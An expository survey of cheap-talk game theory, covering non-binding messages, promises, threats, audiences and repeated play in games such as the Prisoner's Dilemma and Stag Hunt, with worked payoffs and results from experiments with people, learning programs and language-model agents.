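# Cheap talk, communication channels and cooperation between learning agents with diverging goals

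## The games, the messages and the channels

In game theory, cheap talk means messages that bind no one and can't be verified, and sending them doesn't change anyone's payoffs. Economists began to model it formally in the early 1980s. Researchers have since studied people in laboratories, programs trained by reward and language models to see whether cheap talk changes what the parties do when their goals partly differ.

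Suppose two agents must choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Each may first send the other one line of text, and both send "I will cooperate." Nothing enforces the message, and an agent that plans to defect can send it as easily as one that plans to cooperate. Talk has no direct effect on payoffs, but it affects them indirectly when listeners respond to it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, traced the sceptical view that agents should ignore such messages to a verbal confusion between these two effects. A speaker whose interests are close enough to the listener's loses by misleading them, though how close they must be depends on the game.

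### The games

A game is defined by its players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of actions. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950; the story about prison sentences came from Albert Tucker, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

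*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used the payoffs below in a laboratory experiment where people played against a language model. The payoffs come from *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024), which studied pairs of people. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
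| A defects | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

By convention, T is the temptation payoff (37), R the reward for mutual cooperation (30), P the punishment for mutual defection (17) and S the "sucker" payoff for the lone cooperator (0). If B cooperates, A gets 37 by defecting and 30 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 17 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so defection is a dominant action for both. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player would gain by changing its own action alone. Hearing "I will cooperate" doesn't change A's payoffs, so in a single round A does best to defect even if it believes the message.

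The Stag Hunt gives belief more to do. Two hunters each choose between stag, which takes both of them, and rabbits, which one can catch alone. Farrell and Rabin borrowed these payoffs from the game theorist Robert Aumann:

| Stag Hunt | B cooperates (stag) | B defects (rabbits) |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates (stag) | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A defects (rabbits) | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The game now has two equilibria in which each hunter picks a definite action. Either both hunt stag or both hunt rabbits, and both hunters prefer the first. Stag is also the riskier choice. If A thinks that B will hunt stag with probability *p*, stag is worth 9*p* to A and rabbits are worth 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), so stag is better only when *p* exceeds 7/8. A message that raised A's confidence that B will hunt stag from 80% to 90% would therefore switch A from rabbits to stag. But a hunter who has settled on rabbits gets 8 instead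 of 7 if the other hunts stag, and so has a reason to announce stag anyway.

Some experiments also use Snowdrift, in which a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, used the same four payoffs in all three games and changed only their order: T > R > P > S for the Prisoner's Dilemma, R > T > P > S for the Stag Hunt, and T > R > S > P for Snowdrift.

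Most situations that people care about last longer than one round. Repetition lets a player reward or punish what the other did before, but this stops working when both know which round is the last. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, gives the standard argument for a game of twenty rounds. Both players will defect in the twentieth round whatever happens in the nineteenth, so they defect in the nineteenth as well, and so on back to the first. Experimenters avoid the problem with a continuation probability, the chance after each round that another follows. Anwar and Georgalos set it at 0.8, which gives an average of five rounds, and the players never know which round is the last.

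Repetition changes the Prisoner's Dilemma a good deal. Suppose each player either always defects or plays "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the other player defects and defecting from then on. Two grim-trigger players expect 5 × 30 = 150 points each. A player who always defects against grim trigger gets 37 in the first round and then 17 per round for an expected four more rounds, or 105 in all, while the grim-trigger player expects 68. Two players who always defect expect 85 each. These totals rank in the same order as the payoffs in a Stag Hunt. In general, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the continuation probability is at least (T − R)/(T − P), here 7/20 or 0.35. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, though, and which of the two the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do, which talk can influence.

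### What makes talk cheap

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the usual formal version of cheap talk, which adds a round of messages to any game. Each player learns its private information, all players send messages at the same time, everyone sees the messages, and then everyone acts. The payoffs are those of the original game and do not depend on the messages. Every equilibrium of the original game therefore survives as a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information, the listeners ignore them, and no player can do better by changing only its own behavior.

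A binding contract, unlike cheap talk, changes the payoffs. If A and B could sign an agreement that fined a defector 18 points, defecting would earn 19 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector. Cooperating would earn 30 and 0, so cooperation would be dominant. According to the account published with the economics Nobel Prize (2005), cooperative game theory starts from the binding agreements open to the players, while non-cooperative game theory starts from each player's strategies. Cheap talk belongs to non-cooperative game theory.

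A costly signal is credible because only some senders find it worth sending. In the textbook case, an able person finds education worth the trouble and a less able person does not, so an employer can infer ability from a diploma without trusting anyone's word. With verifiable evidence, the sender can withhold it but cannot falsify it. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, combined these cases in one model by penalizing the sender for misreporting. The penalty grows with the size of the lie and with a parameter *k*. Talk is cheap at *k* = 0, and lying becomes impossible as *k* grows without limit.

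Real messages often fall in between. Kartik cites experiments which suggest that people dislike lying even when the experimenter attaches no penalty to it, so chat in a laboratory may not be pure cheap talk. A program trained only on the points it earns has no such dislike unless someone builds a penalty for lying into the reward, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from people to machines.

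### What the messages are about

Some messages report what a party knows. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows her ability when the employer does not. If she would be miserable in a job that did not suit her, she has no reason to lie about her ability. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from what she says. Between these two cases, how much she can convey depends on the bias, which is the distance between the action the sender (Sally) wants and the action the receiver (the employer) wants.

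Other messages announce what a party will do. If a speaker says "I'm off to Eatery 2" to a friend who wants to eat together, the friend cannot check the message against any existing fact. Being believed can also change what the speaker wants to do, since a speaker who expects company at Eatery 2 now has a reason to go there. By contrast, nothing Sally says about her ability can change it. A message about intentions therefore has to pass an additional test to be credible, and most of the experiments on cooperation concern intentions.

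Announcements of intent differ in how many points the sender loses by keeping them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise is a message like "I will cooperate if you do". A sender who keeps it against a cooperating partner forgoes the 7 extra points that defecting would bring in that round. In a threat, the sender announces a punishment, such as "if you defect, I will defect for the rest of the game". Carrying it out also hurts the sender, who gets 17 points a round instead of the 30 that renewed cooperation would have brought. A threat is credible only if the sender would want to carry it out when the moment came. In a conciliatory message, the sender announces a cooperative step or offers to end a conflict, for example by writing after several rounds of mutual defection that it will cooperate next time. If it does so and the other side keeps defecting, the sender loses 17 points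 and the other side gains 20. When a promise and a conciliatory message have the same wording, the preceding conflict distinguishes them.

Promises are also easier to check than threats. An observer can see whether an agent kept a simple promise to cooperate each time it made one. A successful threat is never carried out, so only threats that failed to deter show whether agents follow through. Some threats are not cheap talk, because they change the game. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a prisoner who can credibly say, "if you fink on me, I'll kill you."

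### Who perceives what

A channel can carry a face, a voice or only text. Text leaves out hesitation, tone and expression, which may be harder to control than words and might help a listener judge whether a promise is sincere. Channel observability covers both how much the parties perceive of each other and who else can read their messages. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, each person chatted with one partner, whereas the prompts printed in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) told four language-model agents about to play a Stag Hunt to broadcast a single non-binding word to the whole group. A public promise can reassure several listeners at once, but it also informs anyone who wants to exploit the speaker. An outside reader may even make talk costly. Antitrust law, as Farrell and Rabin note, disapproves of competitors discussing prices, so talk is no longer costless for firms whose messages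 a regulator can read.

Monitoring is how accurately the parties observe each other's past actions. It is separate from how well they see each other, since two agents can see each other's faces perfectly but observe each other's actions poorly, or the reverse. In the working-paper version of their study, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) compared perfect monitoring with two imperfect kinds, public and private. Under public monitoring, both parties see the same noisy report of what happened, while under private monitoring, each sees its own noisy report but not the other's.

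According to Anwar and Georgalos, the signals in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment were correct with probability 0.9 even under the monitoring labelled perfect, and payoffs depended on the signals. If the errors are independent, two players who always choose to cooperate have only about a one-in-three chance of getting through five rounds without a signal of defection. Players can therefore also use messages to sort out what happened in earlier rounds. Anwar and Georgalos removed the noise, so messages in their experiment could help only with rounds still to be played.

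Actions can carry messages too. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) treats bargaining as including a tacit kind, in which adversaries watch and interpret each other's behaviour and each knows that the other is doing so. Experiments "without communication" usually still allow tacit bargaining, so comparing them with experiments that allow messages shows what words add to actions.

### What learning means

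Learning agents adjust their behaviour from experience, but they do so through processes that have little in common. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Garrido-Merchán describes a cheap-talk channel for such a program as an extra output that the other agents receive as input and that no part of the reward depends on. The symbols mean nothing to either side at first, and the sender can learn to use the channel only through the listener's reactions. The problem is also harder when both agents learn at the same time, because each one's environment keeps changing as the other changes.

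In an evolving population, the mix of strategies can change without any individual learning or any strategy changing. Members play one another repeatedly and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those with higher payoffs "reproduce" more rapidly, so their strategies become more common.

Language models in these experiments typically have their parameters fixed by training before the game begins, and they adjust only to the text they are given. Lorè and colleagues gave their agents the payoff table and a record of prior actions and payoffs, updated each round. Anwar and Georgalos reset the model at the start of each of seven games, so only its human partner carried experience from one game to the next. Unlike a reward learner starting from scratch, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing in which "I will cooperate" has a meaning.

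### What counts as an effect

More cooperation does not always mean a higher joint payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, two defectors share 34 points. If talk persuades one of them to cooperate, the cooperation rate goes from zero to one half and the shared total rises by 3; when the second follows, it rises by 23. In the Stag Hunt, persuading only one hunter lowers the total from 14 to 8. Results also depend on how cooperation is counted. With chat before every round, Anwar and Georgalos's participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more often with the language model than with another person, but the gap was 14 points when counting only rounds in which both partners cooperated. Averages can also hide unstable behaviour, since a population's cooperation rate can stay at one half while every member alternates, so Lorè and colleagues measured how often an agent switches action between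 rounds.

A message about intentions is informative if it helps to predict what the sender will do. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), language models exchanged strings of numbers before playing a Stag Hunt. The most common exchange occurred in 18 of 50 runs, and the agent labelled cooperative followed it with one action in nine of those runs and with the other action in the remaining nine. Garrido-Merchán asks for evidence both that messages depend on what the sender privately knows and that listeners' actions depend on the messages, because agents can earn more after a channel opens and still be coordinating by other means. Even informative messages may not improve the outcome. If two hunters truthfully announce that they will hunt rabbits, each learns what the other will do, but they still earn 7 each. In the experiments in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, informative communication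 did not necessarily lead people to the equilibrium that both sides preferred.

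## Theory of messages about private information

In Farrell and Rabin's example, a job applicant named Sally can convey her ability to an employer when their interests match, but conveys nothing when she wants the better job regardless of her ability. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases in between, where the two parties' interests partly match.

### How much a biased sender can convey

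In the best-known version of their model, the sender observes a state θ, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an action *y*. The receiver loses (*y* − θ)², so it wants an action equal to the state. The sender loses (*y* − θ − *b*)², so it wants an action higher than the state by the bias *b*, which both know. If Sally's ability is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1, the employer wants to put her in a job of level 0.4 and she wants one of level 0.5.

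If the employer expects honest reports and believes them, Sally gains by reporting 0.5, which gets her the job she wants. An employer who expects this will subtract 0.1 from every report, but then Sally gains by reporting 0.6. A different code doesn't help, because if the employer could work out each applicant's exact ability from their message, Sally could send the message that an applicant with ability 0.5 would send. So when *b* is above zero, no equilibrium reveals the state exactly.

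Vaguer messages can remain credible because they rule out small exaggerations. Suppose Sally says only "low" or "high", with a cutoff at *a*. If she says "low", the employer knows that her ability lies between 0 and *a*, and it minimizes its expected loss by choosing the average, *a*/2. If she says "high", it chooses (1 + *a*)/2. Sally can no longer raise the action by just 0.1. Switching from "low" to "high" raises it by 1/2, which may overshoot the job she wants.

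An applicant exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise applicants just to one side of it would switch. She wants *a* + *b*, so this point must lie halfway between the two actions:

*a* + *b* = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the employer's actions are 0.15 and 0.65. An applicant with ability 0.3 wants a job of level 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions. Applicants below the cutoff prefer 0.15 and say "low", and those above it prefer 0.65 and say "high".

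When the state is spread evenly over an interval of length *L*, the receiver's expected loss is *L*²/12. The state falls in the lower interval with probability 0.3 and in the upper one with probability 0.7, so the employer's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. In the babbling equilibrium, the employer would always choose 0.5 and expect to lose 1/12, or about 0.083. Sally's expected loss is higher than the employer's by *b*² in each case, or about 0.041 and 0.093. If she could commit to being honest, she would lose only 0.01, so both she and the employer are worse off because she can't.

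With more intervals, the indifference condition must hold at every cutoff, which makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length *ℓ*, then *N* intervals fill the range from 0 to 1 when *Nℓ* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1. Since *ℓ* must be positive, the maximum number of intervals is the largest *N* for which 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals | Cutoffs | Receiver's expected loss |
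|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, closest together near 0 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

At *b* = 0.25, the two-interval cutoff is zero, which leaves no room for a "low" message, so Sally can convey nothing. Even a bias of 0.01 limits her to seven distinguishable messages. The lower intervals are shorter because a sender who is tempted to exaggerate can report low values more precisely.

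A larger vocabulary does not change these numbers. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a wider channel between two programs with partly conflicting rewards will not produce finer messages, and recommends aligning the rewards, making messages costly, or letting one party commit in advance to how it will report. The bound applies only to equilibria, so his claim that no architecture can exceed it is too strong. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) simulated a learning sender whose language never settled and which earned more than it would have in the best equilibrium.

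### Why a channel can stay silent

Babbling remains an equilibrium at every level of bias, even when the two parties want the same thing. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a sender sees which of two equally likely states has occurred, and both parties earn 1 if the receiver's action matches it. They earn 0.5 on average without communication and 1 with a shared code of two symbols. A pair that never develops a code stays at 0.5, and neither party can do better by changing its behavior alone.

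If two programs finish training without using their channel, the learning process may have worked properly but settled on the worse of two equilibria. A bigger channel won't fix this; something has to steer the programs towards the informative equilibrium. But in Crawford and Sobel's model, no informative equilibrium exists with a single message if the bias is 0.25 or more.

Babbling is less plausible when the parties already share a language. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) imagine a sender who makes an unexpected speech. The sender names the state and explains that it gains from being believed if the claim is true, but would have no reason to make the claim if it were false. The receiver knows the sender's payoffs, so it can check this reasoning. Programs whose symbols have no meaning at the start can't make such a speech, so this argument against babbling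 doesn't apply to them.

### Speaking in public and in private

Farrell and Gibbons were mainly interested in who hears a message. A firm wants its bond-rater to think that it is profitable and its union to think that it is not, whatever the truth, so neither has reason to believe what the firm says in private. But if the firm makes one announcement that both can hear, a lie that helps it with one audience hurts it with the other, and telling the truth may be its best option. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

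Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, built a laboratory game with this structure. The sender sees whether the state is heads or tails, and each of two receivers earns 10 points for choosing the action that matches it. The sender would like receiver 1 to believe "tails" and receiver 2 to believe "heads", whichever is true. These are the sender's points if the receivers believe the message:

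| True state | Receiver 1 alone | Receiver 2 alone | Both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | truth 0, lie 10 | truth 30, lie 10 | truth 30, lie 20 |
| Tails | truth 30, lie 10 | truth 0, lie 10 | truth 30, lie 20 |

In private, the sender would tell receiver 1 "tails" and receiver 2 "heads" in both states, so neither receiver learns anything. When the sender addresses both receivers publicly, telling the truth earns it 10 points more than lying in either state, so both can believe the message.

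An extra listener can also make a message lose the credibility it would have had in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Suppose that the sender and receiver 1 each earn 10 points when receiver 1 matches the state, so the sender has no reason to lie in private. Receiver 2's interests are opposed to the sender's. If receiver 2 learns the truth, it takes an action that gives the sender nothing, but if it believes a lie, the sender gets 15. Telling the truth in public then earns the sender 10 points in total, and lying earns 15. The sender would lie, so receiver 1 can't trust a public message. If the sender instead earned 25 points when receiver 1 matched the state, telling the truth would earn more than lying, and even receiver 2 could believe the announcement. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that treaty negotiations held entirely in public might suffer from subversion, because leaders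 would posture for the audience at home.

A public message can be honest in their model if and only if the sender's gains from honesty with each listener add up to zero or more in both states. A sender who would be honest with each listener separately would therefore also be honest with both together. With three or more states, however, a sender may reveal only part of what it knows in private, and a different part to each listener. Such partial honesty may not carry over to a public message. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, gave the sender three possible types and found cases where private messages convey information but no public message is credible.

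A sender may also prefer to keep quiet even when it could be believed. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will be promoted. Both may stay with the firm if each thinks her chances are about even, but a credible announcement would lead the one passed over to leave. A boss who wants to keep both would refuse to speak in public, but might still make meaningless remarks to each in private.

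The 48 Princeton students in Battaglini and Makarov's experiment mostly responded to the audience as the theory predicts. In the mutual-discipline game, senders told the truth 43% of the time to receiver 1 alone, 62% of the time to receiver 2 alone, and 94% of the time in public. In the subversion game, truth-telling fell from 97% with receiver 1 alone to 80% in public, still well above the 50% expected if messages were uninformative. Receivers had more trouble. When senders had 25 points at stake with receiver 1, they told the truth in public 92% of the time, but the receiver with opposed interests acted on the message only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suspect that these receivers considered only their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the other receiver's influence on the sender. Such errors tended to shrink as the students gained experience.

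### Longer conversations

In the models above, the sender speaks once and the receiver never replies. In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) found that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when only one party has private information. An example from Krishna and Morgan shows how this works when *b* = 0.1.

1. Sally says whether her ability is below or above 0.2. If she says "below", the employer chooses 0.1 and the conversation ends.
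2. If she says "above", both of them name a number from 1 to 9 at the same moment, add the two and divide by nine. They continue if the remainder is one of five that they agreed on beforehand, and stop if it is one of the other four.
3. If they continue, Sally says whether her ability is below or above 0.4, and the employer chooses 0.3 or 0.7. If they stop, the employer chooses 0.6.

Neither party can rig the lottery, because if one chooses at random, every remainder is equally likely whatever the other does. The risk that the conversation will stop keeps Sally's first message honest. With an ability of 0.2, she wants a job of level 0.3. Saying "below" gets her a job of level 0.1, a loss of 0.04. Saying "above" gets her the job she wants with probability 5/9 and a job of level 0.6 with probability 4/9, for the same expected loss of 0.04. With any lower ability, she strictly prefers to say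 "below".

The employer's expected loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, a drop of less than 3%. Extra rounds matter more at some biases above 0.25, where a conversation can still help even though a single message conveys no information.

The randomness can also come from the channel. According to *Noisy talk*, a small amount of transmission error can raise welfare at almost every level of bias in the uniform, quadratic case.

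### Repeated advice

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows the sender's bias. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies a receiver who repeatedly takes advice from the same sender without knowing whether the sender is a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposed ones.

Suppose an adviser who knows which of two equally likely states has occurred advises a receiver, who then guesses the state. They do this twice, with 1 point at stake in the first round and 10 in the second. The receiver wins the stake if it guesses right and loses it if it guesses wrong. A friendly adviser wins and loses along with the receiver, and an enemy wins whatever the receiver loses. The receiver thinks the adviser is a friend with probability 0.6. An enemy who lies in the first round gains 1 point, but the receiver finds out and ignores the enemy's advice in the second. An enemy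 who tells the truth in the first round loses 1 point, then gains 10 by lying in the second, for a total of 9.

Both kinds of adviser therefore tell the truth in the first round. The receiver gets good advice when little is at stake, but learns nothing about which kind of adviser it has. Its best choice is still to believe the second message, since it expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points by doing so. But an enemy will deceive it in that round, when the stakes are higher. Reputation keeps an adviser honest only while the adviser has more to gain from being believed later than from lying now.

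Repetition can also help keep an adviser with a known bias honest, because the receiver can threaten to stop listening after a lie. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) studied an adviser and a decision-maker with conflicting interests who face a new problem each time. In some equilibria the decision-maker gets its best possible payoff. But when a punishment hurts both of them, both have a reason to call it off, and no outcome close to the decision-maker's best survives once they can renegotiate. The efficient outcomes that survive are compromises, in which the adviser may tell the truth and the decision-maker may refrain from fully exploiting it. With *b* = 0.1, for example, Sally could report her ability honestly and the employer could place her halfway between the job she prefers and the job it prefers. Each would lose 0.0025 per round, far less than in the best equilibrium with a single message.

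### More than one dimension

The interval result also depends on the state being a single number. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that full revelation can be possible when there are several dimensions and more than one sender. Suppose a receiver chooses a point on a map, and everyone's loss is the squared distance from the point they want. One adviser wants a point north of the receiver's preferred point, and the other wants a point east of it. The receiver can ask the first adviser only about the east–west position and the second only about the north–south position. Each adviser then controls only the coordinate on which it agrees with the receiver, so it has no reason to lie, however large its bias in the other direction.

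### People tell more truth than the theory predicts

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested a simplified version of Crawford and Sobel's game at UCLA, mostly on undergraduates. The sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message about it, and the receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the true number, and the sender earned most if the receiver chose a number *d* higher than the true one. No two students played each other more than once, so they couldn't build reputations. The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those in the experiment.

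| *d* | State and message: predicted | Observed | State and action: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as interests diverged. But except where full honesty was an equilibrium, senders conveyed more information than the theory predicts. At *d* = 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium, the true number averaged 3.25 when the sender said "5", so a receiver could have inferred that it was probably lower than 5.

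Receivers did not benefit from this honesty. At *d* = 4 they earned 65.8 points on average, less than the 71.6 they could have expected from ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5. The messages contained some truth, but receivers took them too literally and let senders pull their choices upwards.

Cai and Wang's main explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. Some senders tell the truth and some receivers believe them. More sophisticated senders name the number they want the receiver to choose, and more sophisticated receivers subtract *d* from what they hear. About 75% of the students fitted one of these types or a type further along the same sequence. A model in which players hold correct beliefs but make random errors also fitted the data fairly well, so the experiment doesn't establish why people overcommunicate.

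Inexperience seems unlikely to fully explain the overcommunication, because Cai and Wang found no clear trend over 31 rounds. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects. The dislike of lying that Kartik discusses could explain why some senders were honest, but not why receivers trusted the messages so much that they earned less than if they had ignored them.

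## Theory of promises and threats

A player can announce a plan and then change it, so Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such a message. The message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed would want to carry out the plan. It is self-signalling if only a speaker who intends to carry out the plan would want to be believed.

"I'm off to Eatery 2" passes the first test because a speaker who expects company there wants to go. It also passes the second because a speaker going somewhere else would not want to send a friend to the wrong place.

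### Promises in a single round

The promise "I will cooperate" fails both tests in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where A does better to defect whether or not B believes it. The Stag Hunt gives a different result for one of the tests:

| A announces "I will cooperate" | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| B's best reply if it believes A | defect | cooperate |
| A's payoff from then keeping its word | 0 | 9 |
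| A's payoff from then breaking it | 17 | 8 |
| Self-committing? | no | yes |
| What a defecting A gets if B cooperates | 37 | 8 |
| What a defecting A gets if B defects | 17 | 7 |
| Self-signalling? | no | no |

Baliga and Morris (2002) define the first test precisely in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*. An action is self-committing when it and the listener's best reply form a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only "I will defect" meets this condition, and it gives both players a payoff of 17. In the Stag Hunt, a promise to hunt stag also meets it.

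### Aumann's objection

Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a self-committing promise may still not be credible, because a hunter who has settled on rabbits will also announce stag. Since honest and dishonest hunters send the same message, the listener learns nothing from it. If B gave an 80% chance that A would hunt stag before the announcement, B should give the same chance afterwards. That is below the 87.5% B needs to hunt stag, so B hunts rabbits.

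Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that a self-committing promise is credible. If A promises to hunt stag and expects B to believe the promise, A gets 9 from stag and 8 from rabbits, so it has no reason to break its word. Aumann's dishonest hunter must therefore doubt that B will believe the promise. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B will believe it, and that B will otherwise hunt rabbits. A's expected payoff is then 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from rabbits. A hunts rabbits but still announces stag, because the announcement raises its expected payoff from 7 to 7.5.

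The dispute is therefore about what speakers expect of listeners. A keeps the promise if more than 7/8 sure that B will believe it and breaks it if less sure, so B is right to believe the promise in the first case and to ignore it in the second. The payoffs don't determine which case will occur. Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument forceful but suspect that talk will still do a good deal to get players to hunt the stag, and Baliga and Morris thought that early laboratory evidence favoured Farrell.

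### When some speakers will never cooperate

Baliga and Morris made the problem easier to settle by giving the speaker private information. Two firms decide whether to invest in a new technology, and each earns 100 from it if both invest. Firm 2's cost of investing is 90. Firm 1's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only firm 1 knows which. Firm 1 never invests if its cost is 110. Each firm also receives a spillover *x* whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself.

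Without talk, neither firm invests. Firm 2 gains 10 from investing if firm 1 also invests and loses 90 if it does not. Even if firm 1 always invested when its cost was low, firm 2's expected payoff from investing would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10.

Now suppose firm 1 announces its cost. If *x* is −1, perhaps because one firm's new software causes trouble for a partner that still uses the old version, a high-cost firm 1 that claims low costs persuades firm 2 to invest and loses 1 as a result. Firm 2 can believe the announcement only because lying would bring this loss, and both firms invest whenever firm 1's cost is low. If *x* is +1, a high-cost firm 1 gains 1 by lying. Firm 2 can then no longer trust a claim of low costs, and investment stops, even though the change in *x* raises the value of joint investment from 9 to 11 for each firm.

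They also proved more generally that if the listener has only two actions and every kind of speaker wants the listener to take the same one, messages convey no information in any equilibrium. A Stag Hunt in which some hunters will go for rabbits whatever they hear meets these conditions, which supports Aumann's argument. Farrell's argument is stronger when each player is sure that the other would cooperate with a cooperator.

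The result assumes that only one side has private information and speaks, and Baliga and Morris found an exception when both do. In one example, *x* stays at +1 and each firm's cost is 10, 90 or 110, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. In the best equilibrium without talk, only firms with a cost of 10 invest. With talk, both firms speak at once, and each says either "bold" or "careful". Firms with a cost of 90 say "careful" and invest only if the other firm also says "careful". The rest say "bold", and those with a cost of 10 invest if the other firm also says "bold".

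A firm with a cost of 110 wants only to make the other firm invest. It says "bold" because that works half the time, while "careful" would work a third of the time. A firm with a cost of 90 accepts a lower chance of the spillover to learn when investing is safe. Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to about 3.7, and the expected payoff of a firm with a cost of 10 rises from 40.5 to about 43.8.

### Rival announcements

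In Snowdrift, unlike in the stag hunt, the two players prefer different equilibria. The payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the lowest two swapped, so a lone cooperator gets 17 and two defectors get zero. If B believes that A will defect, B does best to cooperate, which gives A 37. The message "I will defect" is self-committing, and A wants B to believe it. But B can send the same message, and if both carry it out, both get zero.

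Farrell and Rabin discuss a similar clash between two people who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or a prize fight. If each announces a different destination, the messages don't settle where to go. But they cite a 1994 result by Rabin showing that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, since it can always give in. In this version of Snowdrift, that minimum is 17, well below the 30 from mutual cooperation.

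### When breaking a promise hurts

A promise can lead to cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if the players dislike breaking their word. Suppose both have promised to cooperate, and guilt or shame lowers a player's payoff by *g* points if they defect while the other cooperates, but not if both defect.

| After both promise | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 − *g* |
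| A defects | 37 − *g*, 0 | 17, 17 |

If *g* is above 7, A does best to cooperate with a cooperator, because 30 is more than 37 − *g*. It still does best to defect against a defector. The dilemma has become a coordination problem with the structure of the Stag Hunt, and talk can help the players solve it.

A value of *g* barely above 7 doesn't help much, though. If A thinks that B will cooperate with probability *p*, keeping the promise is worth 30*p* and breaking it is worth (37 − *g*)*p* + 17(1 − *p*), so A keeps it only when *p* exceeds 17/(10 + *g*). This threshold is 94% at *g* = 8, 85% at *g* = 10 and 57% at *g* = 20. Aumann's objection also applies when *g* is below 20, because a player who plans to break its promise still gains when the other believes it. Above 20, cheating a cooperator is worth less than the 17 from mutual defection, so the promise becomes self-signalling.

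For promises to sustain cooperation, both players must have scruples about breaking them, and each must expect the same of the other. If B has no such scruples, B will defect, and if A knows this, A will defect too. In a mixed population where everyone promises but only scrupulous people keep their word, *p* is the share of scrupulous people.

Strictly speaking, these promises are not cheap talk, because a player's payoff now depends on what it said. Farrell and Rabin explain cooperation slightly differently. In their reading of the experiments, people playing for moderate stakes behave as if mutual cooperation carried a psychological reward. If that reward were worth more than 7 points, the game would be a coordination problem even without communication, and a promise would only need to reassure the other player that the speaker will cooperate. When breaking a promise lowers a player's payoff,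 the promise itself creates the reason to cooperate.

### Promises in repeated play

Repetition can do the same work for players with no scruples at all, provided that the continuation probability δ is at least 0.35. That threshold comes from comparing two totals. Two players who use grim trigger each expect *R*/(1 − δ) points in total. A player who defects against grim trigger gets *T* now and *P* in every later round, or *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

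*R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*, which gives δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

At δ = 0.2, for example, cooperation is worth 37.5 points and defection 41.25. Players can't punish defection more harshly, because a player can always secure 17 points a round by defecting. So when δ is below 0.35, no agreement to cooperate in every round can hold, whatever the players say to each other.

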